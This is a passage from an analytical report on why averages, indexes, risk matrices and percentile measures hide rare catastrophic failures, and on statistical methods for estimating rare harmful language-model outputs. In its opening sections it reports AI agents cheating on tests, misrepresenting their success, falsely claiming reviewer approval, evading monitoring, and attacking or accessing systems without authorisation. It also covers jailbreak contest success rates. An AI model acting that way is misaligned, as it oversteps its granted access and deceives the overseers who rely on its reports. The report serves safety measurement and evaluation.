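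A high failure rate is a good reason for concern, but a low rate is weaker evidence of safety. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in an AISI test cheated on cybersecurity tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tests AI agents that use tools, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, so a cheating rate describes a model on a particular set of tasks.

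Some severe behaviour needs its own test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) examined whether a model asked to complete a cybersecurity test would attack targets without permission. A supply-chain attack goes through software or services the target relies on. GPT-6 Astra did this more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such activity, so the result shows what the model attempts, not what it could do with its normal safeguards. A score for cheating on ordinary tasks wouldn't reveal this difference between the models.

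Counting severe cases separately helps if readers know what "severe" means. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions and of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2%, though the two groups may overlap. The cases include agents that merged code without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved it. *Reward Hacking in the Wild* also counts severe incidents separately from the 79% that caused no lasting damage. Neither count separates catastrophes from lesser severe incidents, such as the loss of a database.

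The worst incidents can be too rare to show up in a percentage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Each happened during a cybersecurity test in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, which would appear as 0.0% on almost any chart.

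This rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents, or one in 47,000. That is about 2,600 times the rate in the larger set, mainly because the larger set includes huge numbers of transcripts from ordinary training and testing, where Claude had little opportunity to break into anything. The smaller set is more relevant for estimating what Claude would do with such an opportunity, but it doesn't include the fourth incident.

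### The case for averages

Averages have advantages over reporting the worst thing a model did. Testers can give every model the same prompts under the same conditions, so the results are comparable. In adversarial testing, people change their prompts in response to each model's answers until one causes a failure. Broadwater considers adversarial testing effective for finding weaknesses but points out that it doesn't show how often failures occur and makes models hard to compare.

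An average also becomes more stable as the test grows. If a model fails in 4% of 10,000 independent runs, the margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points. But the worst result tends to get worse with more runs. Suppose the chance that a run does more than *x* units of harm is 1/*x*. The median worst result is then about 145 units in a test of 100 runs and about 14,400 in a test of 10,000. A laboratory that tested the same model with 100 times as many runs would typically report a worst case about 100 times as bad, so the model would look safer at the laboratory that tested less.

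Gray Swan's public contests, in which people try to break through models' safeguards, show how much an attacker's chance of success depends on the number of attempts. In one set of results, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded. In the November 2026 contest, attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model, and 11.4% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant. With 1,000 independent attempts at those rates, an attacker would have a 95% chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra at least once and would be virtually certain to break Nemotron. A report that recorded only whether anyone had succeeded would probably treat the two models as equal, although attempts against Nemotron succeed 38 times as often.

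It is also harder to mislead people with an average than with a few selected transcripts, which can make almost any model look dangerous or harmless. But a developer who picks the benchmark after seeing the results can cherry-pick an average too, and a model trained on the test questions can score well without being safer. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private to prevent developers from training on them.

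These advantages make an average the right basis for comparing models on frequent failures. A developer should look at the success rate to learn whether an update has made jailbreaks easier, but to decide whether to release the model, it also has to find out what the successful attackers obtained.

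## Indexes, registers and dashboards that merge many risks

Unlike an attacker's success rate, which covers one kind of failure, an index or dashboard combines many kinds of risk in one number or chart. A severe outcome can disappear from it if its builders leave the risk out, or if they include it but let good results elsewhere outweigh it.

### How Metaculus builds an index

Metaculus created its indexes for questions that are too vague to forecast directly, such as whether the world will be ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2030. As Metaculus explains, the author of an index picks a set of forecasting questions and gives each a weight. The weight reflects how informative the question is compared with the others, and the author also decides whether a "yes" should raise or lower the index. The result is a weighted average on a scale from −100 to 100. If question *i* has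 probability *p*ᵢ and weight *w*ᵢ, which is negative when "yes" is bad news, a formula that gives this scale is

index = 100 × Σ *w*ᵢ(2*p*ᵢ − 1) / Σ |*w*ᵢ|

The questions in Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* came from a workshop in November 2024. Participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and named three things they would ask an oracle about the world just before then. They narrowed the list to eight questions, and each participant divided ten points among the eight. Two questions tied for the highest preliminary weight. One was about laws that would hold AI developers to their own safety policies and require audits and transparency, and the other was about a public list of AI safety incidents.

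Metaculus says it would be a waste to ask an oracle a question if you think you already know the answer. This rule favours questions with probabilities near 50% over questions about rare events, even when the rare events would change our estimate of a risk much more. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 1%. An event with a 2% chance would raise it to 20% if it happened and lower it to 0.61% if it didn't. A second event has a 50% chance and would only move the risk to 1.1% or 0.9%. The expected squared change in the risk is more than 700 times as large for the first event, although almost everyone could guess that it won't happen.

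In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues chose questions in a way that can detect this. They interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters, produced 75 questions and estimated how much people would learn from each answer about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Metaculus names this work as an inspiration but does not require authors to do this exercise, and it accepts weights based only on intuition.

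Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025) is the unweighted average probability of 39 specific events that may happen within a two-year period. Multiplying the index by 39 therefore gives the expected number of events. Political scientists at the watchdog group Bright Line Watch selected the events. (The index excludes a 40th question, about expert ratings of American democracy.) Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* reports that the forecast for 2027–28 fell from a peak of 47% in late 2025 to 39%, or from about 18 expected events to 15.

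The count gives every event equal weight. If the chance that courts block the certification of an election rose from 1% to 20%, while the chance that ten or more of the president's affiliates receive pardons fell from 90% to 70%, the index would fall slightly. Astral Codex Ten asks whether censoring speech threatens democracy as much as cancelling elections, and says the comparison is hard. Equal weights still involve that judgement, because they assume every event is an equal threat.

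Astral Codex Ten also points out that older democracy indexes, which track past events, can't change until somebody cancels an election, but a forecast can rise from 10% to 50% beforehand. A forecast-based index can therefore give early warning of the severe events it includes, provided that readers look at the separate questions.

### Why a question must be resolvable

A question can enter an index only if somebody can determine whether the event happened. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to leave little room for discretion. Metaculus rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to justify the effort. Questions should also pass Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer them definitively. "Will the US decline as a world power?"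 fails this test, so Metaculus suggests asking several narrower questions instead, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050.

Its general FAQ gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question and suggests asking instead about the country's future score in an annual report on freedom. That question is easier to resolve, but a low score could mean either a bad government or a failed state. This rule affects slow or complicated catastrophes most, because there may be no date on which everyone agrees they happened.

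Other rules keep out severe events for good reasons. Questions should typically not be about harmful acts, since a forecaster with enough at stake might commit the act to be proved right, and they should not spread dangerous information, such as information about biological weapons. Moderators can, and evidently do, make exceptions where the public interest is clear. The Metaculus checklist for moderators gives "when will the losing presidential candidate concede" as an example of a poor question, because politicians under pressure choose vague words. The Democracy Threat Index nevertheless includes a question on whether the loser will refuse to concede.

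A catastrophe can also make a forecasting question about it impossible to resolve. If a war stopped a statistics office from publishing the figure that the question depends on, and the question's author had named no other source, Metaculus might have to declare the outcome ambiguous. Metaculus does not score ambiguous questions, so forecasters who foresaw the war would get no credit.

### Why a question needs forecasters or traders

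Metaculus approves only as many questions as its forecasters can attend to, but some still attract few people. Several questions about the world five years after AGI had between 17 and 85 forecasters. A single extreme opinion matters most when a question has few forecasters, as it did for London.

One question in the Democracy Threat Index, listed by Bright Line Watch, is whether the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket will both show a more than 20% chance that a major party nominates a former president who has already won two elections. This replaces a rare and grave event with one that is easier to observe, but it works only if people bet money on the nomination. *Probabilistic Beliefs in Forecasting and Prediction Markets* (Hassoun, 2026) explains that in thin markets the visible orders reveal only part of what traders believe, because people with moderate views often place no order.

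Traders in a prediction market have little reason to correct a wrong price on a rare event that may be years away. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a catastrophe happens within ten years. It trades at 5 cents, although the true probability is 0.1%. A trader who sees the mistake can bet against the catastrophe for 95 cents and will almost certainly collect $1 in ten years, a total return of about 5%. A savings account at 4% a year would return about 48%. The price can therefore stay 50 times too high. The price can also stay too low if the catastrophe would destroy the market, since nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen.

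Together these requirements favour events that are close in time, fairly common and easy to define. Metaculus counts forecasts of ten years or more among its main interests, so the rules don't exclude tail outcomes altogether. But an author who needs eight good questions can write them much more easily about laws and benchmarks than about a gradual loss of human control.

### Which risks OpenAI tracks

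AI developers face the same choice when they decide which dangers to measure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a high bar for severity. It counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category", with thresholds that trigger safeguards, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

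- plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm
- measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for the harm
- severe: a plausible scenario leads to harm above the bar
- net new: the outcome is not already achievable, at that scale or cost or by that kind of actor, without frontier AI
- instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is felt at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it

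No criterion sets a minimum probability, so a very unlikely catastrophe can qualify. That makes the list better suited to tail outcomes than the frequency cut-offs nuclear engineers use. But the second criterion excludes any risk that no test can track, however plausible it is and even if it could kill millions.

Three areas met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Nuclear and radiological weapons did not because, OpenAI explains, developers can't fully study them outside a classified setting. OpenAI placed them among its "Research Categories", where it works on better tests. It expects nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones and gives priority to research on nuclear risks. Other research categories include a model's ability to copy itself and survive, its tendency to underperform deliberately in tests, and its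 ability to undermine safeguards. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework.

OpenAI also plans to act on risks in its research categories. For example, it plans to strengthen safeguards if it finds a dangerous nuclear capability, and to assume the worst plausible result if a model may be hiding what it can do. The second criterion has a practical justification, since a rule such as "apply these safeguards above this level" needs a way to determine the level. But the criterion is appropriate only for deciding which risks get numerical thresholds. A reader who sees acceptable grades in all three tracked areas could easily assume that the risks left out are small.

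The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had a workstream for "unknown unknowns", new kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified. The 2025 version has no such category, though OpenAI reviews its list of risks periodically and when it learns something significant. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that the framework now applies only to dangers that someone has named and can measure. He argues that revising the list once a danger becomes known is no substitute for treating unidentified dangers as a threat in their own right. The objection is sound, because Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other" scenarios shows that one can reserve some probability for dangers without describing them, even if no test can measure them.

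In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. One reason was that its model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes to another unreleased model. The existing framework tracked cybersecurity but listed the ability to get around safeguards only as a research category.

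### What a law admits

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, defines catastrophic risk by harm rather than by measurement. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also covers harmful manipulation.

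OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets both sets of rules, therefore covers more than its Preparedness Framework does:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in one incident |
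| Must the risk be measurable? | Yes | No |
| Nuclear weapons | Research category | Included with chemical and biological weapons |
| Harmful manipulation | Left out | Included, with an "exploratory" approach |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked, other forms in research categories | Included, mostly with "exploratory" grades |

A severe risk that is hard to measure can enter the second framework but may have little effect there. The grades for weapons of mass destruction cover only biological and chemical threats, so no test result about nuclear weapons could raise a model's grade. OpenAI has no grades for manipulation and relies mainly on monitoring after release. The governance framework does have one rule that helps when measurements are poor. Under it, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

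The words "single incident" create a version of the partition problem. A hundred separate incidents that each kill 40 people would cause 4,000 deaths, and none would reach the threshold. The law's incident reporting is broader and can apply even if nobody has been hurt. Developers must also report a model that deceives them outside a test to subvert their controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A register that includes near misses can reveal a rare danger long before one that records only deaths.

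### How good results offset a disastrous one

An index has to merge the components it includes. In a weighted arithmetic mean, a gain in one component can always make up for a loss in another. In a geometric mean, one very low score pulls the result down sharply. Using only the worst component's score leaves out all the others.

Suppose two AI developers receive scores from 0 to 100 in four areas, where 100 is safest:

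| Developer | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 90, 90, 2 | 68 | 34.7 | 2 |
| B | 65, 65, 65, 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

Developer A ranks first by arithmetic mean even though it has almost no protection in one area. If that area is the security of a model that could help start a pandemic, the ranking is badly wrong. The United Nations Development Programme addressed a similar problem in 2010 by changing its Human Development Index to a geometric mean, so that a high income could no longer fully make up for a short life expectancy.

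The geometric mean helps only if low numbers mean danger. If the same assessor recorded danger instead of safety, A's scores would be 10, 10, 10 and 98, and B's would all be 35. The geometric means would be 17.7 for A and 35 for B, so A would look about half as dangerous as B. The geometric mean of the London forecasts was low for the same reason, since a low probability there meant safety.

The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, shows how much the method of combining grades matters. In the July 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded seven companies in six areas, and each company's overall score was an average. The table shows the three highest-scoring companies. The geometric means use the usual American grade points, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, with 0.3 added for a plus or subtracted for a minus.

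| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C | C− |
| Current harms | B− | B | C+ |
| Safety frameworks | C | C | D+ |
| Existential safety | D | F | D− |
| Governance and accountability | A− | C− | D |
| Information sharing | A− | B | B |
| **Published overall score** | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C− (1.76) |
| **Geometric mean of the grades** | 2.35 | 0 | 1.48 |
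| **Worst grade** | D | F | D− |

"Existential safety" concerns a company's plans for keeping control of AI that is far more capable than people. No company received more than a D for it, yet Anthropic's overall grade was a C+ because its A− grades for governance and information sharing outweighed the D. Google DeepMind overtakes OpenAI if companies are ranked by either their geometric mean or their worst grade. It would also do so, by 1.28 to 1.17, on an arithmetic mean that gave existential safety half the weight.

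OpenAI's geometric mean of zero is partly an artefact of scoring an F as 0. If every grade were worth 1 point more, OpenAI's geometric mean would be 2.70 and Google DeepMind's 2.56, which would restore the original order. The geometric mean makes sense only on a scale where zero means "none", and school grades are not such a scale.

Using the worst grade requires no such assumption, but it has drawbacks. If a company improves in five areas and its worst grade stays the same, its result does not change, and adding an area can lower the result but never raise it. The best choice for a safety scorecard is to publish the average and the worst grade side by side. The institute also publishes the grade for each area, so a careful reader can find the D, though a headline that quotes only the C+ will omit it.

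### Risk matrices

Many organisations place risks in a grid, called a risk matrix, rather than scoring them from 0 to 100. The matrix has grades of likelihood on one side and grades of severity on the other, usually from 1 to 5, with cells coloured from green to red. Some users multiply the two grades to rank their risks.

Multiplication fails when each grade stands for a tenfold step, as is common for rare events. Suppose likelihood 5 means once a year and likelihood 1 means once in 10,000 years, while severity 1 means one death and severity 5 means 10,000 deaths. The following risks all cause one expected death a year:

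| Frequency | Deaths per event | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Once in 10 years | 10 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Once in 100 years | 100 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Once in 1,000 years | 1,000 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Once in 10,000 years | 10,000 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

Adding the grades would give 6 for each risk and treat them as equal, because adding exponents multiplies powers of ten. Multiplying the grades instead favours moderate risks and ranks the catastrophe at the bottom, tied with the yearly accident. The open-ended top grade makes this worse, because an event that killed 10 million people once in 10,000 years would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year and still score 5.

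In the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because many very different risks share a cell or colour. The grades also depend on subjective judgements, so two people can place the same risk in different cells.

Cox showed that a risk matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order when severity rises as probability falls, which is the usual pattern for disasters. In a matrix with two grades on each side, where probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, a hazard rates "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if only one is. If the two values always add up to 0.75, a hazard with 0.375 for each has an expected loss of 0.141 and rates "low", while one with a severity of 0.7 and a probability of 0.05 has an expected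 loss of 0.035 and rates "medium". Cox called such matrices "worse than useless" because every "medium" hazard in this example has a smaller expected loss than every "low" one, so a manager would do better to choose at random.

In that example the matrix ranks the rare severe hazard too high, whereas multiplying grades ranked it too low. The error can go in either direction, depending on where the boundaries lie, and a reader who sees only the colour can't tell which. A matrix is still a quick way to start a discussion, and if it plots each hazard in its cell, readers can see which ones are in the most severe column. Most of the problem comes from reducing the cell to a colour or a product and sorting hazards by it.

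### The risk priority number

Car makers used a similar product for decades. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways in which a part can fail and grade each from 1 to 10 on three scales: severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection, where 10 means that the company's tests are least likely to catch the problem. The risk priority number is

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

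and ranges from 1 to 1,000. Companies often required action above a fixed value such as 100.

Among a million cars, engineers expect a brake fault in 1 car in 10,000 and a rattling panel in 1 in 100.

| Fault | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Cars affected | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 | 100 | $100 million |
| Rattling panel | 3 | 7 | 5 | 105 | 10,000 | $2 million |

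The estimate of harm assumes that one brake failure in ten kills someone, that a death counts as $10 million, and that repairing a rattle costs $200. The brake fault does 50 times as much harm, but the rattle has the higher number and is the only one above 100. Multiplying the grades doesn't measure harm, because the grades aren't amounts. A severity of 10 means death and a severity of 3 means an annoyance, so the first is far more than three times as bad. The thousand combinations of grades produce only 120 different numbers, so very different faults often tie.

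In 2019 the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the number with an "action priority" of high, medium or low. Engineers use the three grades to look up the priority in a table that puts the most emphasis on severity, then occurrence, then detection. In the example, the brake fault gets high priority and the rattle gets low priority.

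This corrects the ranking but doesn't guarantee that a rare catastrophe gets attention. If the brake fault's occurrence grade fell from 4 to 3, about 1 car in 100,000, its priority would drop from high to low, because the company's tests are good at catching it. That may be reasonable for one car model, where about one death would be expected. But the table would also give low priority to a fault that could kill a million people, if it had the same occurrence and detection grades, because severity stops at 10. The scale was built for vehicles, where harm has a natural limit, and it is unsuitable for hazards without one.

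### What a percentile leaves out

Banks can measure their losses in money, so they don't need grades. Their traditional risk indicator was value at risk, a percentile of the possible losses over a fixed period. A bank whose 99% value at risk is $10 million has at most a 1% chance of losing more than that over the period, but the figure doesn't show how much more it could lose.

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases. If VaRᵤ is the percentile at level *u*, expected shortfall at level *α* is

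ES = 1/(1 − *α*) × ∫ VaRᵤ d*u*, with *u* running from *α* to 1

For the 10,000 test runs described at the beginning, the 99th percentile of harm was 0 because only 100 runs did any harm. Expected shortfall at 99% is the average of those 100 runs:

(100,000 + 99 × 1) / 100 = 1,000.99

If the worst run had done ten times as much harm, the percentile would still be 0, while expected shortfall would rise to about 10,001. The ordinary mean would also rise about tenfold, from 10 to 100, but it would be much smaller than expected shortfall because it includes the 9,900 harmless runs.

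A percentile can also give a misleading total when someone merges several risks. Suppose a bank has two independent loans, each with a 0.8% chance of losing $100 million and otherwise no loss. The 99% value at risk of each loan is zero, because a default is less likely than 1%. The chance that at least one of them defaults is

1 − 0.992² = 1.59%

so the value at risk of the two together is $100 million. A dashboard that added up the separate figures would show zero. Expected shortfall is $80 million for each loan and about $101 million for both, so the sum of the separate figures is too high but never too low. Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath made this property one of their requirements for a sound risk measure in 1999, and value at risk fails it.

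### The change in bank regulation

In 1996, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, began to base capital requirements for trading losses on value at risk. Banks that used their own models calculated the 99th percentile of losses over ten days. After the 2008 financial crisis, the committee concluded that this measure did not capture the risk of extreme losses. It proposed replacing it with expected shortfall in 2012 and adopted the change in its 2016 standard, at a level of 97.5%.

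The new level keeps the figure almost the same if losses follow a normal distribution. Value at risk at 99% is then 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and expected shortfall at 97.5% is 2.34. The two differ more when extreme losses are more common. If the chance of a loss greater than *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*³, a fairly typical pattern for financial returns, expected shortfall is about 11% higher than value at risk.

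The difference is much larger for positions whose losses are concentrated beyond the percentile. Suppose a bank's only position is insurance that a trader has sold, with a 0.5% chance of costing the bank $1 billion. The position adds nothing to the old measure, 99% value at risk, so the trader could earn the premium while appearing to take no risk. Expected shortfall at 97.5% is 0.005/0.025 × $1 billion, or $200 million.

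Expected shortfall is harder to check than value at risk. To test a 99% value at risk, a supervisor counts the days on which losses exceeded it, which should be two or three in a year of 250 trading days. Testing expected shortfall also requires checking the average size of those losses, which is hard to estimate from so few days. Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that no scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score for honestly reporting expected shortfall alone, as the Brier and log scores do for probabilities. Fissler and Ziegel later found rules that do this when value at risk and expected shortfall are forecast together. The Basel Committee still uses value at risk to test banks' models, although it bases the capital requirement on expected shortfall.

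### Estimation error

The larger cost is statistical. With 1,000 independent observations, a 99% expected shortfall is the average of only ten losses, and the largest of them can dominate it. The following standard errors are large-sample approximations, as a share of the true value:

| Distribution of losses | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 5% |
| Fat tail (chance of exceeding *x* proportional to 1/*x*³) | 10% | 21% |

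For normally distributed losses, expected shortfall can be estimated almost as accurately as the 99th percentile. For the fat tail, its error is twice as large as the percentile's, and an analyst needs about four times as much data to match it. Yamai and Yoshiba, two economists at the Bank of Japan, found the same pattern in simulations in 2002. If the chance of a loss exceeding *x* falls only as 1/*x*, as with the random numbers that never settle on an average, expected shortfall is infinite and no amount of data will help. The 99th percentile is still finite, but it is a poor measure of a danger whose average harm is infinite.

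A larger error is usually worth accepting to measure the right quantity, as long as the indicator's publisher also gives the range of uncertainty. But expected shortfall can't include a disaster that is missing from the data. The laboratory's correct 99% expected shortfall is 1,001. Suppose it had carried out only 1,000 of its 10,000 test runs, chosen at random. There is a 90% chance that it would have missed the disastrous run and calculated a figure of about 1. Otherwise, the figure would have been about 10,001.

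## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose an AI model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. A test of 5,000 queries has a 99.5% chance of containing no such answer. But a service that handles a million queries a day would produce one dangerous answer a day on average, and one that handles a billion would produce 1,000.

Longer tests help only slowly. A clean test of 5,000 queries rules out failure rates above about 0.06%, which is 600 times the true rate in this example. If the failure rate is *p* and the tester takes *N* independent answers, the typical error in the measured rate, as a share of *p*, is about

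1 / √(*Np*)

Measuring a one-in-a-million rate to within 10% takes about 100 million answers, and a person or a judge model has to grade them all. Researchers are looking for ways to estimate such rates from a few hundred or a few thousand answers.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from a substitute model that fails often, then corrects for the difference between the two models. If the substitute gives the answers *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the estimate is

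failure rate ≈ (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model under test gives answer *x*, *q*(*x*) is the probability that the substitute gives it, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The ratio *p*/*q* is the answer's weight. A tester with access to both models can calculate it exactly, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes.

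Suppose a model answers a certain request harmfully one time in 10,000, and the substitute does so half the time. If both models choose among harmful answers in the same proportions, every harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 answers from the substitute would be harmful, which gives an estimate of

250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001

with a typical error of about 4.5%. Direct sampling would need about five million answers to be as accurate, and 500 direct answers would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful one.

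The method works less well if the substitute fails differently from the original. The next table splits the same 0.01% failure rate between harmful answers that are blunt and those that look like ordinary advice.

| Answer | Model under test | Substitute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 99.99% | 49.9% | Not needed |
| Blunt and harmful | 0.002% | 50% | 0.00004 |
| Disguised and harmful | 0.008% | 0.1% | 0.08 |

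The estimate is still right on average, but it is too low most of the time. A sample of 500 answers from the substitute has a 61% chance of containing no disguised answers, and the estimate is then about 0.002%, a fifth of the true rate. If one disguised answer turns up, the estimate rises to about 0.018%. If the substitute could never give a disguised answer, the estimate would omit those answers however many samples the tester took.

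### Unsafe versions of open models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how often apparently safe models fail when someone repeats a question. They used 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, such as a request for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. Five open-weight models answered each query once, always choosing the most likely next token, and then 10,000 times with some randomness.

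| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one try | Queries with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries, which does not mean that 74% of its answers were harmful. Broadwater's repeated tests count queries in the same way.

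Mistakes by the judge model could explain part of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, 63% of perfectly safe queries would be flagged at least once in 10,000 answers. But if the judge made such mistakes equally often for every model, the rate could not be much above one in 50,000, because otherwise more of Olmo-3-7B's queries would have failed. At that rate, the true share of Llama-3.1-8B's queries that fail would still be about 68%.

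Angell and colleagues make a substitute by comparing a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on safe and unsafe examples. They then add a multiple of the average difference to the activations while the model writes, which makes harmful answers more likely. They keep the substitute close to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities and switching to the original after the first few tokens. Blending also ensures that the substitute can give any answer the original can, although some may remain very unlikely.

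With 1,000 answers per query, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 directly sampled answers. The method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless queries, and its advantage was greatest where these failures were rarest.

The comparison leaves out queries for which 10,000 direct answers contained no harmful one, so it can't show whether the estimates are right for the rarest failures. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside evaluators of closed models usually lack. It also needs a judge that recognises harm even when a capable model disguises it. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering. In a long conversation the tester would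 have to multiply the weights from every turn, and a few conversations with very large weights could dominate the estimate.

### How much the wording matters

A low probability of a harmful answer to one wording of a question is weak evidence about other wordings. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 versions of each query without trying to defeat any safeguards. For a query about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated a 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ probability that Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully. For the most dangerous rewrite, they estimated 28%. If people used the original and its 25 rewrites equally often, the average probability would be at least 0.28/26, or about 1.1%, which is more than 80,000 times the original's.

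Direct sampling supports the high estimates, because the riskiest rewrites soon produced harmful answers. The low estimates are harder to trust. For Phi-4 and a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹², but the true risk could be much larger if the substitute rarely gave the relevant answers.

Grok-3 refused to rewrite four queries about biosecurity, so this part of the study covers only 309 queries. As in the study of translated requests, a model's refusals removed some of the most dangerous subjects from the sample.

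### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tried to forecast rare failures from small tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the elicitation probability of each of up to 1,000 queries, which is the probability that an answer to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

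The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score falls along a straight line:

ln P(score > ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

where *a* is negative. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives the score that about one query in *n* will exceed:

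ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The line implies that −ln *p*, where *p* is the elicitation probability of the riskiest query, shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose *p* is 10⁻⁴ for 100 queries and 10⁻³ for 1,000. The exponent, ignoring its sign, shrinks from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. The forecast exponent is then 2.25 for 10,000 queries, 1.69 for 100,000 and 1.27 for a million, which correspond to probabilities of 0.56%, 2.1% and 5.4%.

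Ten points don't determine a line precisely. Even if the true relationship is straight, the estimate of how fast the score rises is typically off by about a third. In this example, that error alone would put the forecast between 0.9% and 3.9% for 100,000 queries, and between 12% and 49% for a billion.

### How the forecasts compared with outcomes

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with results from much larger sets. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The baseline in the table fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

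| Quantity forecast | Average error, fitted tail | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

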